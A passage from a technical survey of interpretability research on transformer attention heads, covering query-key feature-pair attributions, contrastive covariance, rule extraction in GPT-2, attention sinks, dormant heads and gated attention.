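where S_ac = u_aᵀWu_c / √d. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the numbers S_ac as potentials. The weights fix them once and for all, and the prompt determines only the activations that multiply them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the terms QK attributions and list them by size for a given head and pair of tokens. (To allow for the rescaling before each layer, they first apply a linear approximation of it to the feature directions.)

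In an invented example, the token "where" activates the features "asks for a place" at 2 and "end of question" at 1, while "Rome" activates "city" at 3 and "capital" at 1. The potentials are 0.5 for "asks for a place" with "city", 0.1 for "asks for a place" with "capital", 0 for "end of question" with "city" and −0.2 for "end of question" with "capital". Multiplying each potential by the activations of its two features gives terms of 3, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The last three cancel, so the score is 3, the same as the term for "asks for a place" with "city". That pair adds nothing on a prompt where either of its features is inactive, because its term is then zero.

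A term's effect depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own size, because positions compete in the softmax. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. The terms that pair the key-side bias with query-side features or with the query-side bias are the same for every key, so they have no effect. The terms that pair the query-side bias with key-side features can differ between keys, and they make the head favor certain tokens whatever the query is. Even a large term from a feature pair can be irrelevant if it is the same at every position, as the term of 3 would be if every word in the text were a city. Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions at the competing positions, including negative ones, but they have to look through them by hand to find those that matter.

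### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues show a strong link from the first "Sally" to this prediction, but they don't show why the heads attend to that token, because the attention patterns are frozen.

Kamath and colleagues first find the heads responsible for each link between a feature at one token and a feature at a later token. For each head, they compute a "head loading", which is the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention weight between the tokens, and how strongly its OV circuit turns the first feature's direction into the second's. They only link features in adjacent layers, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between.

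A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions showed two preferences, one for names of any kind and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" up or down. They did so only inside the QK circuits, so the information available for copying stayed the same. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. (They had to edit this many heads partly because others compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.)

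In Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah describes the ideal induction head in the same terms, with a feature X on the query side matching a feature for "preceded by X" on the key side. "Name of an aunt or uncle" is a looser version of "preceded by Aunt". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an even looser match in the same model, where a head attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound.

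Several pairs of query-side and key-side features can contribute independently to one attention score. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Here the query-side feature "Mary" interacted with the key-side feature "token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" on the query side interacted with the same feature on the key side. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak. The query-side bias also favoured name-related features on the key side, so these heads seem to attend somewhat to names in general.

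"Sally" must also receive the information that it follows "Aunt". In the textbook induction circuit, a previous-token head provides this using position alone. In Haiku, the attention scores of the heads that moved "Aunt" information to "Sally" came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. Position probably matters too, because in a text that mentioned several people with titles, each name would have to attend to its own title. Kamath and colleagues leave open how this happens.

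### What distance does to a feature pair

The expansion above has no term for distance. In GPT-2 it doesn't need one, because the position vector is part of the residual stream and shows up as ordinary features. In a model with rotary encoding, the combined matrix depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes it as W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, where τ is the distance and R_τ is the corresponding rotation. Each feature pair then has a different potential at each distance.

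How much the interaction between a query feature and a key feature changes with distance depends on which coordinates they use. In a pair of coordinates that rotates by θ radians per token, a query and a key that start out aligned contribute to the attention score in proportion to cos(θτ), where τ is the distance between them in tokens. With θ = 1, the contribution falls from 1 at distance zero to −0.99 at three tokens, so features that increased attention now reduce it. With θ = 0.001, the contribution is still 0.995 at a hundred tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* paired subcomponents of the weight matrices instead of autoencoder features, and found that within one attention layer some pairs interacted very differently at different distances while others interacted about equally at all of them. With rotation, the bias terms also no longer drop out, because bᵀW_Qᵀ R_τ W_K b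 varies with distance and can make the head attend more to nearby or distant tokens.

### Choosing an answer

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The heads responsible attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. According to Luger and colleagues, the matching query-side feature represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also increased attention to tokens with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text requires a choice between options.

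Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side at option B, and in further runs they also injected them at option A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which supports the claim that these features guide the choice. These tests don't show how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine to produce the "correct answer" feature, but reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

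The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this can't be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model processes "1945" before it has any information about the question, so no feature at that token can mark it as correct. The post examines three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, chosen for accuracy of at least 90% in both orders, and lists the heads that together made up 80% of the direct effect on the right answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical.

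This is good evidence that those heads can be useful without correct-answer features, but weaker evidence about what they use when the question comes first. An attention score is a sum over many feature pairs, so the same head could attend to the right option through one pair in one order and a different pair in the other. A list of heads would not reveal this difference, as the author acknowledges. The tests also did not include Haiku.

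### Pairs that lower a score

Features can also make a head attend less to a token. In an example from the November 2025 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Haiku correctly answered every question in a set of 129 two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent preceded each one. The "correct answer" feature was usually still stronger on the correct option, but the heads that normally select that option no longer attended to it reliably.

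The team found almost no interaction between a refusal feature on the query side and "correct answer" on the key side, though a negative one might be expected. Instead, the refusal feature interacted with features for harmful phrases, which lowered the scores of tokens carrying those features. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs in the same head. That number alone would not be convincing, because about one pair in 3,000 would be as negative in a normal distribution, and a large dictionary has an enormous number of pairs. But both features were active on these prompts, and suppressing the refusal feature on the query side of some middle-layer heads restored most of the lost accuracy. Weakening the harm feature at the correct option did not consistently do so. Anthropic notes that error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in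 ways it had not characterised.

Whether a feature raises or lowers a head's attention score can also depend on which feature it is paired with. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that can attend from the colour back to "banana". In the "concordance heads", pairing "banana" with yellow raised the score and pairing it with red lowered it. In the "discordance heads", the effects were reversed. On the prompt with "yellow", they then added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, without changing the "banana" features. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

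The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a query-side feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacted with the "5" or the "6" on the key side. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either task that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one stated.

### From single prompts to a head's general behaviour

QK attributions explain one attention score on one prompt, and a plausible list of feature pairs can suggest a rule that is too broad. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues examined a head that attends from the last three digits to the "1". The attributions paired a feature for the digits with a feature for "1", which suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only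 up to 1986.

Autoencoder features may also be poorly suited to explaining attention, because training selects them for reconstructing the residual stream. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn matched features directly from queries and keys, with one query direction and one key direction per feature. They struggled to reproduce attention patterns accurately with few active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features did not help. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional query-key pairs could not describe attention faithfully, and moved on to features with several dimensions.

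*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) decomposes attention scores into feature pairs in a model trained further to attend sparsely, which leaves fewer connections to explain. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) instead uses directions taken from the head's weights. It finds that in a toy model, a few of these directions account for attention only when the features of interest are present.

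### Contrastive covariance

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a property the researcher specifies and find which directions, and how many, a head uses to match it. Their method needs no autoencoder or training and has four steps.

1. For each query vector q, take one key vector k⁺ that matches the query on the chosen property and one, k⁻, that doesn't. Both have the same value of every other property.
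2. Average the table of products qkᵀ over many matched pairs to get C⁺, and over the mismatched pairs to get C⁻. (Lee and colleagues call these covariances, although they don't subtract the means.)
3. Subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever the two kinds of pair have in common cancels.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, ΔC = UΣVᵀ. This breaks the table into pairs of directions, with the query direction in U, the key direction in V and the strength of the pair in Σ. The number of pairs needed to reach 99% of the summed squared strengths is the rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up.

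For example, suppose queries and keys have one coordinate for colour and one for shape, each +1 or −1 at random. The query (1, −1) could have the matched key (1, 1), which shares its colour, and the mismatched key (−1, 1), which differs from the matched key only in colour. Over many queries, the product of the query's and key's colour coordinates averages 1 for matched pairs and −1 for mismatched pairs. All other products of a query coordinate and a key coordinate average zero in both. So ΔC has a 2 in the colour entry and zeros elsewhere, and the decomposition returns one pair of directions, both along the colour coordinate.

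Lee and colleagues tested the method on a task where they knew the correct ranks. They trained a single attention head on sequences of 16 vectors, each a random mixture of two hidden properties and one of ten labels, plus noise. Another vector, the selector, had the same values of the two properties as one of the 16 but encoded them through different random matrices. The head had to attend to the matching vector and output its label. The properties were lists of r₁ and r₂ independent numbers, so the correct ranks were r₁ and r₂.

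The method recovered both ranks as long as r₁ + r₂ was smaller than the dimension of the head's queries and keys, which was 8 or 16. To test the directions, Lee and colleagues swapped part of the correct key vector with the same part of another key vector, chosen at random from the sequence. Swapping the parts that lay in both recovered subspaces moved all of the attention to the other position. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

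When r₁ + r₂ exceeded the head's dimensions, the head compressed both properties into overlapping directions, which is superposition within a single head. Components of the two properties interacted, and the method no longer returned the true ranks. Lee and colleagues think softmax makes such compression workable because the correct position only has to score higher than the rest. It is not yet known how often this compression happens in real language models.

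Even with enough room, the head matched each of the independent numbers separately instead of treating a property as one unit. A researcher who asks about property 1 gets a correct answer about it, but the model may divide the information differently. The method also can't find a property that nobody thought to test.

### Categories and boxes in Llama 3.1-8B

Lee and colleagues first studied "filter heads" in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model. These heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a mixed list followed by a category, and chose the three heads whose attention most favoured the right items. They took the query from the last token and used items in the category as matched keys and all other items as mismatched keys. Because the matched and mismatched keys came from different words, differences unrelated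 to the category could cancel only on average.

For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), ΔC had rank 1, so a head with 128-dimensional queries and keys needs about one direction per category. Exchanging the parts of the keys that lie along these five directions moved attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more than exchanging a random five-dimensional part did. Some attention didn't move, so these heads also use something that the five directions don't capture.

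The second test used prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", with nine objects in nine boxes and a question about one of the objects. Earlier work had found that models can retrieve the box by matching either the object's place in the order (the second object goes with the second box) or its identity (jam goes with the jam box). Both methods give the same answer, so the attention pattern alone can't distinguish them.

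Lee and colleagues separated order from identity by changing what the matched and mismatched pairs had in common. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object, shuffled the objects' positions, and compared the box in the matching position with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they paired each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object, and compared the two objects' boxes. Order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and identity 9 or 10. These numbers levelled off as prompts included more objects, so the heads don't seem to use a separate dimension for each object.

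Swapping either the order part or the identity part of two keys shifted some attention to the wrong box. Swapping both parts shifted most of the attention there, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The order test used objects that had not been the queried object when the researchers computed ΔC, so the result can't depend on the word "jam" alone.

The two subspaces also allow a version of QK attribution. Since the score is linear in the query, splitting the query vector into an order part, an identity part and a remainder splits every score in the same way:

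score = order contribution + identity contribution + unexplained remainder

In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, although identity also had more dimensions. The order part gave some support to the wrong box, which the final attention pattern could easily have hidden. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards order because Lee and colleagues remove the order part first. They ran the same interventions on filter heads and on binding in Qwen 3-4B Instruct, and report interpretable, low-dimensional subspaces in both models.

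### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Attending to a token matters only if the head then copies something useful from it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, combine the QK and OV circuits to predict when a feature of a head's output will be active. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small. An output feature with input direction r has the activation

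h = ReLU(Σ_t A_t Σ_c g_c(t) V_c), with V_c = u_cᵀ W_Vᵀ r

Here A_t is the attention weight on position t, and g_c(t) is the activation of input feature c at that position. The value score V_c measures how much feature c promotes the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention weights depend on the potentials S_ac. Three kinds of rule follow from how V and S combine.

A skip-gram rule, written "[c] … [a] → output feature", arises when S_ac and V_c are both positive, so that a token with feature a attends to an earlier token with feature c, and copying from that earlier token activates the output feature. For example, one feature in GPT-2's first layer is active on "then" when "If" appears earlier. "If" has a value score of 0.139 and a potential of 0.132 with "then".

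An absence rule arises when another key-side feature, which Friedman and colleagues call a distractor, has a higher potential with the same query but a negative value score. For example, another first-layer feature is active on "com" at the end of a web address because "com" attends to "://", but "twitter" suppresses the feature if it appears in the text. The potential of "com" is 0.097 with "twitter" and 0.079 with "://". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

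An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose "://" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, and two filler words have scores and values of 0. The weight on "://" is e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79, so the weighted sum of the values that reaches the output feature is also 0.79. If "twitter", with a score of 3 and a value of −0.1, replaces one filler word, the weights become 0.26 on "://" and 0.71 on "twitter", and the sum falls to 0.19. If the feature needs 0.3 to become active, it is now off, even though "com" matches "://" as well as before. The pair that turns the feature off here has a positive potential, whereas the refusal feature in Haiku worked through a negative potential that lowered scores directly.

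The same competition produces counting rules when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. Suppose n tokens have a value of 1 and m tokens have a value of −1, all with equal scores. The attention-weighted sum of the values is (n − m) / (n + m), so the output feature can be active only if the first kind of token is more frequent. A head can also count a single kind of token against an attention sink. If each copy of a word has a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 2, one copy receives 12% of the attention, two together receive 21% and three receive 29%. An output feature with a threshold of 25% would be active when there are at least three copies. Friedman and colleagues found a few such features in GPT-2, including one in the first layer whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times.

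### Why top examples hide absence rules

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. This can't reveal an absence rule, because a distractor keeps a text out of that collection. The top examples for the web-address feature would all be web addresses, and nothing in them would show that addresses containing "twitter" were missing. To notice, a researcher would have to already suspect the rule and collect texts that ought to activate the feature but don't. Researchers can find the rule in the potentials and value scores without any examples.

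It is less clear how common absence rules are. Friedman and colleagues say in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. They also report distractors for the majority of features overall, with the share rising in later layers. Their criterion is generous. They take the strongest skip-gram pair for each output feature and check whether any other of the 24,576 input features has a higher potential and a negative value score. Many of those input features may rarely occur in the same text as the pair.

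Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and on average the output feature was less active on those texts. In a test on the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added up to four copies of a word that triggers the distractor to the start of texts that matched the rule. The feature's activation fell further with each copy. Distractors therefore suppress features, even if many of those found from the weights have little effect on ordinary text.

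### How well the rules predict features

The full dictionary allows about 600 million feature pairs for every output feature, so Friedman and colleagues needed a shortlist. They took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query-side features with the highest potentials. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of each pair's value score and potential or by a gradient, which estimates how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of training texts. They turned the top pairs into skip-gram rules and predicted that the output feature would be active whenever any rule matched.

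Ranking by weights alone can put useless rules near the top. For the "If … then" feature, the highest-ranked partners of the key "Both" included features for positions 69 and 81. The texts in the experiment were 64 tokens long, so those rules could never match. The gradient method found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but it also raised more false alarms.

Friedman and colleagues could describe a majority of the sampled features well with around 100 skip-gram rules. They tested the rules on sets made up half of the texts that activated a feature most and half of random texts that did not activate it. They scored the rules by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) with recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict). Always predicting "active" would give an F1 of 0.67 on such a set, so scores need to be well above that to mean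 much. The test is also lenient on rules that are too broad, because random texts rarely resemble the texts that activate a feature. For example, a web address with "twitter" in it would show that the absence rule is missing, but a random sample is unlikely to include one.

Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds closely to a token, so "[If] … [then]" can be read as a statement about the text. In later layers, input features already summarise context, so describing them in terms of tokens requires nested rules, such as "[a] … [b] … [c]", and some account of the MLP layers in between. This makes the rules harder to read but doesn't by itself explain the lower scores, because the test checks for input features, not tokens. Friedman and colleagues suggest that input features may be a poor basis for describing later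 layers. Later layers also have more distractors, which would lower the scores because the scored rules contain no exceptions.

Another possible cause is that the search assumes the same key-side feature both attracts attention and supplies the content. A head that checks whether the previous word is an adjective may attend to that word because of its position, then copy the fact that it is an adjective. In such a head, no single feature has both a high potential and a high value score, so a search that starts from value scores can miss the feature that directs attention.

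## Attention heads that act only on some inputs

Many attention heads are useful only in some contexts. An induction head, for example, is useful only when the current token has occurred before. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active at a token if it adds a substantial vector to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds almost nothing. The same head can be dormant at one token and active at the next. If a head is dormant on half of all texts, its average attention pattern doesn't show how it behaves in either state.

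### How a sink turns a head off

Unlike a neuron, an attention head has no threshold below which it outputs zero. Its attention weights must sum to one, so it always outputs a weighted average of value vectors. That average can be close to zero if the value vectors cancel out, or if nearly all the weight falls on vectors that are already close to zero. In language models, heads mostly produce a near-zero output by attending to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. The sink's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, which Guo and colleagues call a value-state drain.

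Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive how short the sink's value vector has to be. Suppose a position gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output there has length at most δ, and the longest value vector has length V. Then

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head gives the sink an attention weight of 0.95, the other tokens share the remaining 0.05. With value vectors of length at most 10, those tokens can cancel at most 0.5 of the sink's contribution to the output. For the output to be no longer than 0.1, the sink's value vector can therefore have a length of at most (0.1 + 0.5)/0.95 ≈ 0.63.

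*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks can only be solved with a sink. In the task studied, a head must output the average of the earlier tokens at one trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head attended to ordinary tokens at a position without the trigger, their value vectors would each have to be close to zero, because their content is random and the vectors would not reliably cancel. The head would then have nothing to average at the trigger. At positions without the trigger, it must therefore put nearly all its weight on the marker that starts every sequence, which has no content. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights can all be zero, so a head can solve the task without attending to the marker.

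The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. It also requires an output of almost exactly zero, while a head in a language model may only need an output small enough to do no harm. Still, the task resembles real cases. Ran-Milo cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

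The first token suits this role because it can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its key or value. If every text begins with the same marker, the first token's key and value are identical on every prompt. They vary little even without a fixed marker, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed enormous activations in a few coordinates of the residual stream when placed first. The rescaling before each layer divides the residual stream vector by its length, which preserves those few coordinates and almost nothing of the token's identity. First tokens therefore have nearly the same key, and a head can learn one query direction that matches it.

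These enormous activations are not essential for attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, an extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed their measure of how common sinks are (46.0% without the step, 44.7% with it).

The attention sink's key is almost the same for every prompt, so the prompt turns a head on or off through the query and the other tokens' keys.

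### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues designed a toy task in which they knew when a head should be active. Each sequence starts with a marker, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. The sequence continues by two rules:

1. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random from a fixed table of probabilities, which depend only on the current character. Guo and colleagues estimated this table from Shakespeare's text. (A pair of neighbouring tokens is a bigram.)
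2. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before. If "h" comes before "t", for example, "h" also comes after it. These three characters are the triggers.

The transformer trained on this task has one attention head and one MLP layer. The MLP layer can learn the probability table, because the table depends only on the current character. Copying requires the previous character, which only the head can supply.

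The trained model divided the work between the attention head and the MLP layer. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. At the other 61 characters, it mostly attended to the start marker, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing the MLP layer brought predictions from the table close to chance, while copying stayed well above chance. Zeroing the head made copying worse than chance and left predictions from the table unaffected. Zeroing is a fair test of dormancy here because a dormant head's output is already close to zero.

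### How sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other

Sinks kept growing in this model after it had learned the task. Both kinds of error were close to zero within 1,000 training steps, yet the marker's attention score continued to rise and its value vector continued to shrink. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the MLP layer already knows the table. At a character that is not a trigger, let α be the attention score of the marker, β its value vector, and 0 the score of each of the M other tokens. The head's output is

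(e^α β + sum of the other value vectors) / (e^α + M)

The MLP layer's prediction is already correct here, so anything informative that the head adds makes it worse. Training can't shrink the other value vectors, because the head needs them for copying, but it can reduce their share of the output by raising α. β then makes up more of the output, so any information in β does more harm, and training removes that information. Once β is harmless, raising α further helps again.

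Guo and colleagues prove each half of this loop separately. If β stays fixed at a vector with equal entries, α grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so its growth slows but doesn't stop. If α stays fixed at a large value, β approaches a vector with equal entries, which adds the same amount to every logit and therefore doesn't affect the prediction. If β starts with random values, its length shrinks to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial length.

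The same analysis allows a solution without a strong sink, in which β exactly cancels the other value vectors. This solution depends on the proof's simplifying assumption that the number of times each character has occurred is fixed. In real sequences these counts vary, so one fixed β can't cancel the other value vectors in every sequence. The models Guo and colleagues trained ended up with a large α.

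If this explanation is right, sinks should not form without softmax. With ReLU attention instead, the toy model learned both rules within 200 steps, and the marker's score did not rise, nor did its value vector shrink. Guo and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and the value vectors of both tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that either change causes the other. The evidence that they reinforce each other comes mainly from the toy model, where Guo and colleagues could remove the softmax.

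### A head that is active on code

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. It is head 25 of layer 16, counting both from zero. (One sentence of their paper has 26, but the rest of the paper has 25.) Nearly all of the head's attention went to sinks on three random Wikipedia samples, while its patterns were varied on three GitHub samples.

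They then set the head's value vectors to zero and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Loss rose significantly on GitHub text. It barely changed on Wikipedia text, so the small remainder of the head's attention contributed little there as well. They show these losses only in a plot, without giving numbers.

Guo and colleagues chose head 25 because the condition for its activity is easy to describe. The conditions for two other heads in the same layer are less clear. Head 28 is more dormant on GitHub and more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is dormant on some texts and active on others, but shows no visible difference between the two sources, so whatever controls it must vary within each source. Even for head 25, "code" only describes the kind of text, and the head could be responding to brackets, indentation or variable names, since each could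 produce the same contrast.

### Neurons that turn heads off

In some cases a single neuron helps control whether a head is active. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied several copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. In the median head of one medium-sized copy, the vector the head wrote when it attended to the start marker was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A neuron that pushes attention towards the marker therefore makes the head's output smaller.

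Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons using the weights. At the current position, a neuron with output vector w_out changes the query of a head in a later layer by a multiple of W_Q w_out. The effect on the marker's attention score is then proportional to

h = (W_Q w_out) · k_marker

where k_marker is the marker's key and w_out is scaled to length one. When the neuron's activation is positive, a positive h means that it raises the marker's score, and a negative h means that it lowers it. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons of the first sort attention deactivation neurons.

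In an invented example, the marker has a score of 1 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The marker gets a weight of e/(e + 9) = 0.23, and the others share 0.77. If a neuron adds 5 to the marker's score and doesn't change the other scores, the marker's weight becomes 0.98 and the others share 0.02. Their contribution to the output becomes 35 times smaller, although their weights relative to each other stay the same.

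The score h is only a heuristic, because a changed query can also alter the attention scores of the other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly for head 0 in layer 5 and neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest h for that head of any neuron in its layer. They removed the neuron's contribution only from this head's input, and only at the current token. Where the neuron had been active, the head now attended less to the marker and its output vector was longer. The effect increased with the neuron's activation. They give five more examples, enough to show that the mechanism exists but not how many heads depend on it.

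### Three ways to define "inactive"

Researchers often identify dormant heads by their attention to the first token. But a head can be quiet without a sink if it attends to several tokens with short value vectors, and a head with a sink can have a large output. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared six scores:

| Based on | Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
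|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Average weight on the first token | high |
| Attention weights | Average entropy (how spread out the weights are) | low |
| Value vectors | Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Value vectors | Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Head output | Length of the output at the last token | low |
| Head output | Average length of the output over all tokens | low |

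They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, making twelve scores in total. Different scores mostly classify different heads as inactive. When each score was used to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads chosen by any value, output or entropy score were also among those with the most attention on the first token. Some disagreement is expected, because an ideal previous-token head puts all its weight on one token and so has the lowest possible entropy even though it is fully active.

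Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested which scores identify heads that a model can do without. In 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, they used the scores to select heads anew for every prompt, then zeroed those heads. They measured how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, within 1% of the original model's.

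Selecting heads by their attention to the first token allowed 4.61% of heads to be zeroed on average, compared with 12.18% when using the best of the other eleven scores for each model. This comparison somewhat favours the other scores, since eleven scores have more chances to do well than one. But one of them, the average output length relative to the layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. The difference was sometimes very large, as in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, where first-token attention identified 1.46% of heads and relative output length identified 19.54%. First-token attention was the best score for three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it identified 11.04%.

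The thresholds help explain why first-token attention did so badly on OLMo-2. To select 15% of the heads in the Instruct model on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at an average first-token weight of just 0.077. About 8% of a head's attention is too little for the first token to be a sink in any ordinary sense. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the threshold for the same share of heads was 0.265, and the selected heads were in different layers. The threshold for relative output length varied far less, from 0.435 to 0.473 across three tests.

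By those thresholds, a head can count as inactive even if its output is 45% as long as its layer's average. The model could still answer equally well without all such heads, perhaps because other heads compensated or because the questions didn't need what these heads provide. An average of 12% could come from heads that are inactive on only some prompts or from heads that are inactive on every prompt.

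### Sinks that carry something

A head can have a long output even when it isn't responding to the input. Fesser and colleagues examined sinks in vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. In DINOv2-G, they found two kinds of sink that look the same in the attention pattern. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Others had value vectors of ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same vector at every patch, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

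Setting the short value vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, whereas zeroing the broadcast ones changed it substantially. But replacing a broadcast vector with the one from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with the value vector of an ordinary patch. The tested heads therefore seem to add something close to a constant. Such a head would appear active under zero ablation but nearly dormant under mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place. Mean ablation is the more relevant test of input dependence. Language models may differ from these vision models, in which every patch can attend to every other.

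### Heads with gates

If sinks exist because softmax can't output zero, a model with some other way to silence a head shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention step:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(W_g x)

Here o is the head's weighted average of value vectors, x is the residual stream at the current position (after rescaling), and W_g is a new matrix of learned weights. The sigmoid function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the gate's numbers are all close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, wherever it attends.

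They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured how much attention went to the first token:

| Gate | Attention on first token | Mean gate value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | |
| Own gate for each head, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 0.116 |
| Own gate for each head, a single number | 7.3% | 0.172 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 |
| Gate on each value vector, computed at the attended token | 29.7% | 0.221 |
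| Learned constants, the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 |
| Own gate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.653 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, and that gate depended on the current token and could close. A sink gives a head the same control, because each head has its own attention weights, and its weight on the sink depends on the query and can approach one. This is good evidence that heads in gated models still switch on and off depending on the input, and that they do so with the gate instead of the sink. Low gate values alone would be weaker evidence, because they could come from heads that are always nearly closed. Constant gates could also keep heads nearly closed, but models with constant gates kept much of their sink.

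Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates computed from the current residual stream removed attention sinks with little effect on perplexity, but gates computed from the position or the raw token embedding left strong sinks. The raw embedding contains no information about the token's context, so the switching in these models apparently depends on more than the current token.

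Some other changes to attention don't let a head turn off. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), a paper on what it calls softmax attention's missing ability to abstain, describes gates that act on the attention weights themselves. The gated weights still sum to one, so the head must still output an average of value vectors.

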